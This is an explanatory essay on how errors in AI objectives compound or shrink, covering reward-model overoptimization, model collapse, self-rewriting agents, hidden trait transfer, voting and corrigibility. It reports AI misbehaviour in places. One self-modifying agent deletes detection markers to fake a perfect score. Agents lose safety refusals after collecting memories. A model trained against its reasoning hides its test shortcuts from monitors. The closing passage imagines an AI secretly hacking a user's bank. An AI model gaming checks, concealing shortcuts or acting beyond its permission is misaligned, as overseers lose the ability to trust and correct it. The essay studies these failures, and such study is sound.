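A utility function that leaves something out can cause a large error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is measured by a number, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

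Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four numbers equal 5. After that, diversity and well-being lose more than revenue and engagement gain. When revenue and engagement reach their maximum of 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at 0 and the total has fallen to 14.1.

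Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits something people care about eventually makes them arbitrarily badly off, however the system optimizes it. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The other is that an omitted good can fall low enough to cause such losses. The error in the objective then grows as that good declines, so no small ε bounds it in every situation. Tětek and colleagues rule out unlimited losses by assuming that utility lies between 0 and 1.

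Errors can also be small for nearly all answers and enormous for a few. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether developers can limit the damage by keeping the trained policy close to the original one. Developers usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for an unchanged policy and rises as the policy gives more weight to answers that used to be rare.

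Suppose a policy behaves as before, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer whose reward is too high by more than t. The average reward rises by at least 10, while the answers hardly improve. If the original policy gave such answers with probability 1/t³, the KL divergence is 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore earn a high reward from errors alone while staying close to the original. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed, with probability e⁻ᵗ for example, the KL divergence stays near 10, so penalizing it has some effect.

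*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise found that the tail of the error distribution matters. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. If the errors were also independent of the true value, their theory says that more optimization should keep helping. Experiments often show the opposite, and they suspect that the errors depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For normally distributed values and errors, they found that among outcomes scoring above a high threshold m,

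average true value ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if large errors tend to go with low true values. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the true value rises by 0.8 for every unit of score. With b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by 0.25 per unit. A light tail is therefore no protection if the error varies a lot and favours bad outcomes. (Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves treat the case in which the true value varies more than the error, where the ratio is always positive.)

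### Over-optimizing a learned reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how a reward that looks good at first can fail under pressure. A model gives one of three answers:

| | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88, because the third answer is rare. The best-of-n method has the model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept answer's average quality is 0.74 when n is 1 and peaks at 0.84 when n is 4. It then falls to 0.73 at 20 answers and 0.47 at 100, while the average reward keeps rising.

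Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimized answers against the small models and watched the gold score. For best-of-n, it followed

gold score = d·(α − β·d)

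where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula. A penalty on KL divergence merely stopped the optimization earlier. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores.

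More recent work shows how slowly extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the best achievable improvement, leaving out constants:

improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons in which someone says which of two answers is better, and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization risks making the answers worse. If data are the limit, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted well for reward models of three sizes. The gold model again stood in for people, so the exact numbers may differ for human judgments.

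Methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, decline in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

A single measure of success can also miss the damage. In *CriticHack* (2026), the overall success rate of robots trained on image-based rewards rose while one kind of failure became more common. The usual test, which checks for a fall in overall performance, would have missed this.

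### The error and its cost

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model stayed the same throughout, so its error for any given answer was no larger after 60,000 candidates than after one. Searching more candidates changed which answer was chosen, and so the same error had worse consequences. The agent with a million outcomes is another case where the values stay fixed but the consequences get worse. Here the conditioning of the choice matters, and there is no growing value error for the one-line model to describe.

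*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends this argument. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. However, a larger model does not necessarily exploit errors in its objective more. When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

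An agent's score can rise while the true value falls because the agent searches more widely against a fixed reward model, or because a later version of the agent has worse values than an earlier one. The value error itself grows only in the second case. Developers can't distinguish the cases from the score and true value alone, so to detect this growth they have to compare how the earlier and later versions rate the same outcomes.

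Learned values do change in repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, developers collect new judgments on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) followed four such rounds with small language models and a simulated judge. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. The gap between reward and gold score narrowed from round to round when each new reward model learned from all the judgments so far and each new policy started from the original model. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

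The starting point of each policy made a large difference. When Wolf and colleagues instead started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged optimization had also made its answers less varied, which left less room for improvement. Starting each new policy partway between the old starting point and the latest policy led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

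Restarting from the original model sets the one-line model's amplification factor for the policy's acquired faults to zero, whereas continuing from the last policy carries those faults forward. After a restart, the reward model's remaining errors act as fresh errors. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that repeated learning can reduce value errors, as long as the policy does not inherit earlier faults.

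### Limited optimization and doubt

One reply to the example of a million outcomes is that an agent need not search for the highest rating. An agent that examines a thousand outcomes loses only 0.002 on average. Marklund and colleagues likewise find that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. But the right amount is hard to find. Huang and colleagues point out that developers may not know how many candidates it takes for best-of-n to start doing harm, especially since the number differs from prompt to prompt.

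Their own method, which they call pessimistic, limits how much more likely any answer can become. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by

(rating − λ)/β

and drops every answer rated below λ. The number β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.001 in our example, the agent picks the bad outcome about once in 7,000 choices and loses 0.014 on average, however many outcomes it can examine. This is worse than the best random search but far better than a loss of 0.9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while that of the pessimistic method did not fall. A developer still has to choose β, and the best choice depends on the unknown size of the reward model's error.

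A rare mistake in the rewards may also affect ordinary training only slowly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient, a training method that raises the probability of answers with above-average reward. They proved that, in a simplified model, wrong rewards for answers the policy almost never gives hardly affect training for a limited time, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. If the policy initially gives an answer with a probability of one in a million, and the reward for that answer is wrong by 1, the guarantee keeps the policy within 1% of the correctly trained one until about time 1, in units where the vector describing each answer has length at most 1. Each further unit of time would require an initial probability 22,000 times smaller. Training may stay on course for much longer than the guarantee covers.

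Shang and colleagues also found that a wrong reward can help. If a mediocre answer is more common at first than the best one, training can get stuck on it for a long time. Rewarding the mediocre answer less than it deserves can then speed up progress toward the best one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must leave unchanged all goods that its objective omits. Any increase in revenue or engagement is then a gain overall, because omitted goods such as diversity and well-being cannot fall. But the designers omitted those goods because they could not measure them or did not think of them, and for the same reasons it is hard to tell the agent to leave them alone.

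An agent can also treat its values as uncertain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models instead of one, so that disagreement between them can serve as a warning. A cautious agent takes the lowest of their ratings. If one model rates the bad outcome 1 and another correctly rates it 0, the agent avoids it. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds, taking either the average or the lowest rating. With small reward models, neither matched training one model on all the data, but with larger ones both came close. The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If they have all learned the same mistake from the same judgments, they all rate the bad outcome 1, and the agent still picks it.

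## Errors passed on through retraining and successor models

If all of an agent's reward models learn the same mistake, its developers may still find and correct it before they train the next version. This is harder when the agent writes part of the next version's code or training data, because the successor can inherit the mistake before anyone notices it.

### How far self-update has come

Anthropic began publishing figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, partly to show how far AI is building the next version of itself. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, Claude took part in more than 90% of the research but did none of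 the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic screens every action of its internal agents before it is carried out. In August, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. This count excludes any flaws that the screening missed.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting up to a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which models to deploy.

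METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can check only part of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

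So self-update is already routine at these companies, though people still direct it. The published figures measure how much work AI does and how fast capability improves, but not how many errors pass from one version to the next.

### Growth of capability and growth of error

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when a small gain in capability leads to further gains that are at least as large. The answer depends on one number:

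R = research gain × share passed on / rate at which progress gets harder

The research gain is how much a better model would speed up later research if there were no obstacles. The share passed on is the part of this benefit that reaches the successor after testing, review and training. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

R can change as development proceeds. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of the benefit reaches successors, and returns to 0.75 halfway to the limit of what the current research approach can achieve. These numbers are illustrative because the available evidence does not yet allow direct estimates of the gain or the other quantities.

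More researchers and computing power speed up progress in this model without changing R. A gain has to reach a successor before it can help again, so even with unlimited research effort it grows by at most a factor of R per cycle. With R = 1.5 and a cycle of six months, that limit is a factor of 2.25 per year. For capability, R therefore corresponds to the amplification factor in the one-line model, and each development cycle is one repetition.

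Burtsev concludes that progress can be fast without R exceeding 1, and that R can exceed 1 without fast progress. In the scenario with the weakest feedback, R never reaches 1, yet AI still brings human-level systems forward by 2.7 years. METR's estimate is compatible with R being above or below 1.

Each error has its own amplification factor, separate from the rate at which the models improve. A bug that developers copy unchanged into every version has a factor of 1. A successor might be far more capable than its predecessor but keep only half of its bad habits, which is a factor of 0.5.

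Releasing versions more often still makes growing errors grow faster, and shrinking errors shrink faster, in calendar time. If an error grows by 10% per version, it grows by 21% a year with two versions a year and by 46% with four. If it instead shrinks by 10% per version, it shrinks by 19% a year with two versions and by 34% with four.

Burtsev also considers several organisations that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work. The combined R is 1.1, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers, so gains grow across the pair although neither company could sustain them alone. A flaw that spreads between companies through shared tools or published text could grow in the same way, though Burtsev's model deals only with capability.

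### Training on a model's own output

The growth of inherited error is easiest to follow when each model learns only from text that the previous model wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that set and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They call this decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original text. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the models degraded only slightly.

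The same thing happens to a model that consists only of a mean and a variance. The first generation is 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. Each later generation is 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve with the mean and variance estimated from the previous generation. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but the variance is slightly more likely to fall than to rise. After a thousand generations, the median variance is about 1/25,000. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. The average variance over many runs nevertheless stays at 1, because the variance becomes enormous in a few of them, so anyone who looked only at the average would miss the collapse.

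Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old data with keeping it. They worked out the case of linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs and has to learn the d weights from T examples. The examples contain random noise of variance σ². For normally distributed, uncorrelated inputs, the first model's expected squared error, leaving aside the noise that no model can predict, is

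E = σ²·d/(T − d − 1)

Every later model learns from T new examples whose answers come from its predecessor, again with noise added. If each new data set replaces the old one, the model in effect starts from its predecessor's weights and adds an independent error of the same typical size. The squared errors add, so after n generations the squared error is n·E.

Now suppose that each generation keeps all earlier data. The old data taken together lead to the old weights w(n−1), while the new data alone would lead to w(n−1) plus a fresh error f(n). As the new data make up only one part in n of the total, the combined fit is

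w(n) = w(n−1) + f(n)/n

The expected squared error is then

E·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With ten weights, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, E is 0.1:

| Generation | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | 0.164 |

The amplification factor is 1 in both columns. Keeping the old data doesn't repair any error, and the first generation's error remains in full, but the total stays bounded because the new errors keep shrinking. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in small language models, whose test error rose over a few generations when new data replaced the old, but not when the old data was kept.

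The limit of π²/6 depends on the fresh errors being random and independent. If every new data set instead shifts the weights in the same direction by an amount b, the total shift is b·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which has no upper limit. It grows slowly, reaching 5.2b after 100 generations, compared with 100b under replacement. Keeping old data therefore greatly reduces the shift from a constant bias, such as OpenAI's goblins, but doesn't keep it below a fixed limit.

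Keeping all the data also takes more and more compute, because the hundredth model has to learn from a hundred times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that needs less compute, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of all the data so far. The error ended up higher than when models used all the data, but it appeared to level off.

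### Selected data

Companies usually filter generated text before they train on it, which changes the mathematics. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed the process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Suppose people look at many answers and choose one, with a probability that rises exponentially with its rating r. If the next model learns from the chosen answers, its output changes as follows:

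new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^r

Over many rounds, the highest-rated answers take over, which is an improvement if the ratings are right. But suppose two answers are equally good and raters slightly prefer one, by 0.1 on this scale. This constant bias makes the odds of the preferred answer over the other grow exponentially, by 10.5% per round, until the other has practically vanished. Starting from equal shares, the odds reach 2.7 to 1 after ten rounds and 148 to 1 after fifty.

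Fresh data can stop this early. If a tenth of each training set were original text in which both answers are equally common, the raters' taste would still raise the favoured answer's share, but the share would settle at about 69%.

Selection can also remove errors. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) trained models to calculate matrix eigenvalues and to summarise news. Training on generated answers made the models worse, but filtering those answers with even an imperfect checker could prevent the decline. A program that recalculates an eigenvalue supplies information the model did not have, much as executed outcomes did for the robot-arm planner. It can remove answers with wrong eigenvalues, but it won't filter out patterns in the answers that don't affect the eigenvalues.

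### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also update itself without retraining its language model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, built an agent that reads its own program while running, changes it, tests the result and continues from the new version. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Gödel Agent uses a language model's judgment and a test score instead of a proof.

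The agent can also rewrite the code that decides on and carries out its updates. The finished agent solved 64.2% of a set of mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 28.0% for the same kind of model with an ordinary prompt to reason step by step. However, performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 optimization runs and ended below its starting level in 14.

The agent therefore usually recovered from bad changes. The two percentages don't show how quickly it recovered or whether the failed runs were still getting worse when they ended. Because they are based on test scores, they also don't show whether the agent's aims or caution changed.

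Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept every working version of a self-rewriting coding agent in an archive. New versions could branch off from any older one, so a bad change did not have to affect all later agents. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports. An archive does not protect against this kind of error, because the version with the hidden fault looks like the best one.

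Choosing changes by their test score has another weakness, which Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe in their theorem on self-improving agents. An agent that learns from a limited number of examples needs some assurance that what worked on those will work on new cases. The standard guarantee depends on capacity, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Leaving out constants, the gap between performance on the examples and on new cases is at most about

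√(capacity / number of examples)

With a capacity of 10 and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.01. If the agent doubles its capacity with every self-update and gathers no more data, the bound grows by a factor of 1.41 each time. It reaches 0.32 after ten updates and passes 1 after fourteen, when it no longer guarantees anything because an error rate can't exceed 1. Each update may still raise the agent's score on the examples it has.

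Wang and colleagues proved that a single limit on the capacity of all the models the agent can reach is both necessary and sufficient for such guarantees. Without this limit, changes that look beneficial can make a learnable task unlearnable. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap. In their simulations, agents with this rule remained able to learn where purely score-driven agents did not. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, however. Large neural networks often do well on new cases even when their capacity is far too high for the standard bound, so an agent that exceeds the limit may still perform well.

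### Safety loss and goal drift

Some updates make an agent more useful and less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect memories of its own earlier work. Afterwards, the share of harmful programming requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The language model itself had not changed. In another example, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds had pleased customers and began to offer them when nobody had asked.

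The figures for the coding agent compare its behaviour before and after it collected memories. Two measurements are not enough to tell whether the loss has levelled off or would continue with more experience.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) followed drift over more rounds. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual questions, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. As they describe it, the model mainly critiques and revises its output, so the experiment may reveal more about long tasks than about successive versions of a model. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the overall distribution of outputs, with each weighted to fit people's judgments of drift.

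On average, the index rose at first, levelled off by the third to fifth cycle and stayed below 0.44, the study's threshold for serious drift. This looks like an amplification factor below 1, but the procedure also flattens the average by stopping any run whose index crosses the threshold, which removes the runs that drift furthest. The trend also differed between tasks, rising in 68 and staying flat or falling in 121.

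Other figures are hard to reconcile. Sahoo and colleagues give the share of tasks that converged as 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another. They also count 3,780 cycles, which would mean that all 189 runs lasted the full 20 cycles, although runs were supposed to stop once they converged.

A high index does not necessarily mean that something went wrong, because correcting a false answer also changes its meaning. In programming, the index rose to about 0.35 while the quality of the programs improved by 18.3%. The results for factual questions are more concerning, because quality rose by only 3.8% and all 170 violations of the rules Sahoo and colleagues had set occurred in that group. More than half of these violations were fabrications.

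### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can fail because training data can pass on a flaw without containing any trace that a filter could find. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this. The researchers told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Number lists from a model with harmful tendencies likewise made the model trained on them more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

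The effect was largely absent when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Let the teacher differ from the common starting model by a small change Δ in its parameters, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to such changes. The teacher's outputs then differ by J·Δ. If the student starts from the same model and takes a small training step toward these outputs, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJ·Δ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

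Δ · (JᵀJ·Δ) = |J·Δ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. With a different base model, the same outputs correspond to different parameter changes, and the argument no longer applies.

In this approximation, the student cannot overshoot either. If it trains until it matches the teacher's outputs, it acquires only the part of Δ that affects those outputs, which is never larger than Δ. A chain of students that all start from the original model would therefore pass on the trait with an amplification factor of at most 1. This is an inference from the linear calculation, since Cloud and colleagues measured a single transfer from teacher to student. The inference doesn't cover chains in which each student starts from its teacher's parameters, and so already has the trait, or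 chains in which someone selects the outputs that express the trait most strongly.

Hidden transmission also seems easy to disrupt. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced most of it to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. Excluding these places from training removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts was often enough to do the same.

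## When correction makes errors shrink

Once Schrodi and colleagues knew where in the text the hidden transmission happened, they could stop most of it. Correction generally depends on finding how far off the current result is. Numerical analysts do this with iterative refinement, which Wilkinson proposed for systems of linear equations. It can produce an accurate answer from a rough procedure.

### Measuring what is still wrong

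The method starts with a rough solution and measures the residual, the amount by which that solution misses the requirement. It then solves approximately for a correction that would remove the residual, adds the correction to the solution, and repeats.

Suppose a program has to solve 7x = 1 but can divide by 7 only roughly, by multiplying by 0.14. Its first answer is 0.14, which leaves a residual of 1 − 7 × 0.14 = 0.02. The correction is 0.02 × 0.14 = 0.0028, so the second answer is 0.1428. The third is 0.142856, and the true value is 0.142857 to six decimal places. Each round leaves 2% of the previous error, even though every round uses the same rough division.

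The residual has to be more accurate than the answer. If the program rounds 7x to two decimals, it gets 1.00 at x = 0.1428, computes a residual of zero and stops. If it measures every residual as 0.001 too high, the answer settles at 0.143. In the one-line model, the rough division sets the amplification factor and the faulty measurement adds the fresh error. Programmers therefore often compute the residual with twice as many digits as the rest of the calculation.

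An ill-conditioned problem can defeat the method in two ways. Take the equations

x + y = 2

x + 1.001·y = 2.001

The exact solution is x = 1 and y = 1. But x = 2 and y = 0 satisfies the first equation and misses the second by only 0.001, so anyone who measures residuals to the nearest hundredth would accept it. The corrections can also go wrong when the residual is exact. If the rough solver uses 1.0008 in place of 1.001, each round leaves a quarter of the error in y. If it uses 1.0004, which is off by only 0.06%, each round multiplies the error by 1.5 and reverses its sign. In general, the condition number times the solver's relative error has to be well below 1 for the corrections to shrink the error reliably.

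For an agent, a failed test or a user's complaint can serve as the residual. The agent that misread the dates on the scanned letters would find no residual if it checked the file names against its own reading of the instruction. A user who knows the date of one letter could find the mistake at once. In DAgger, the expert who labels the situations the learner encounters provides this kind of outside measurement.

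### When training lowers the measurement

Unlike the answer in iterative refinement, which has no influence on how the program measures its residual, a model in training can influence how developers measure its errors. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to check whether it takes shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. If training also penalises the content of that reasoning, the model can lower the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

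Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

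If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted telltale words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run that didn't score the reasoning, these words stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

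Such accidents can last for several model versions. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The exposure makes these models' written reasoning weaker evidence that they aren't hiding anything, although it doesn't prove that they learned to do so.

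Even a small amount of concealment adds up. Suppose a model has 100 visible flaws and each round of training halves the number still visible, but one in five of the flaws that disappear is hidden rather than fixed. After ten rounds, developers can find almost no flaws, but about 20 remain hidden. The visible flaws have an amplification factor of 0.5, and the hidden ones have a factor of 1.

### Majority voting

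Several copies of a model can correct one another without measuring a residual. If each of three copies is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

This assumes the worst case, in which two wrong copies always give the same wrong answer. A second round can then take the majority of three such majorities, and so on:

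| Error rate of one copy | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0023 | 0.000016 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The amplification factor here depends on the size of the error, unlike in the one-line model. When the error rate p is far below 0.5, each round multiplies it by about 3p, so small error rates shrink faster and faster. Near 0.5, each round increases the distance from 0.5 by about 50%. Repeated rounds take any starting rate below 0.5 to 0 and any above 0.5 to 1. These two ranges of starting rates are the basins of attraction of 0 and 1.

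The formula holds only if the copies' errors are independent. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10% of questions, but on 2% of questions they all make the same mistake. The error rate falls to 3.9% after one round of voting and 2.1% after two, but it never drops below 2%. If every copy made the same mistakes on all 10%, voting would not lower the error rate at all. In METR's tests, repeated runs of an agent on the same task usually all succeeded or all failed, so voting would help less there than the formula predicts.

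The vote itself must also be reliable. If the count comes out reversed 1% of the time, the error rate settles at about 1%. If it is reversed more than one time in six, the lower basin disappears, and the error rate approaches 0.5 from every starting point.

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar scheme for AI agents, called reliability amplification. He wanted to build a strong agent by combining many calls to a weaker one, and to repeat this several times. If the strong agent makes ten calls and any bad call spoils the result, a failure rate of 1% becomes nearly 10%. After a few rounds, failure would be almost certain. He therefore added a step in which three agents discuss the task, propose one action each, and vote on which proposals they approve of.

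Suppose combining calls multiplies the failure rate by ten, and the vote then works like a simple majority. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the full cycle makes the agent more reliable. A failure rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, so the next cycle starts with a higher failure rate. The full cycle reduces failures only if the starting rate is below about 0.33%, much lower than the 50% limit for voting alone.

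Agents also face difficulties that copies of an ordinary calculation do not. A task may have many good answers, and agents that choose different ones may be unable to agree. In that case, if each agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, voting never gets the failure rate below 1%. In a longer task, if the agents approve the first step of one agent's plan and that agent later fails, the result is ruined unless the others can continue the plan. If one agent is hostile and much cleverer than the other two, it may persuade them to approve a proposal whose flaw they can't see.

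### A million correct steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

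For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is wrong with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.001, a single answer per move gives practically no chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

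The errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter answers. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. When they tried to repair badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent.

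The experiment is strong evidence that voting can keep execution errors from building up. But every prompt included the strategy, and each move had one correct answer. If the strategy had been wrong, the copies would probably have agreed on the wrong moves. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the result as a repeated process whose error contracts to nearly zero. It cautions that its model matches the voting system only in structure and does not cover open debate between AI models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

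### The case for a corrigibility basin

In these voting schemes, people decide in advance how to correct errors. A more ambitious idea is for an agent to help correct its own values. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it. Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible agent would become more so over time. If so, developers would not have to get its values exactly right on the first attempt.

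The argument works only if the agent wants people to fix its flaws, the agent can find those flaws or help people find them, and each round of changes fixes more flaws than it adds. A reply in the 2018 discussion *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* turns the idea into a plan: reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, determine whether and in what sense this creates a basin, and make the agent competent enough to be inside it.

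The first premise allows for serious mistakes. In an example from the discussion, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI secretly hacks into the user's bank, unaware that the user would object. According to the reply, this shows a lack of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it had kept the hack secret because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

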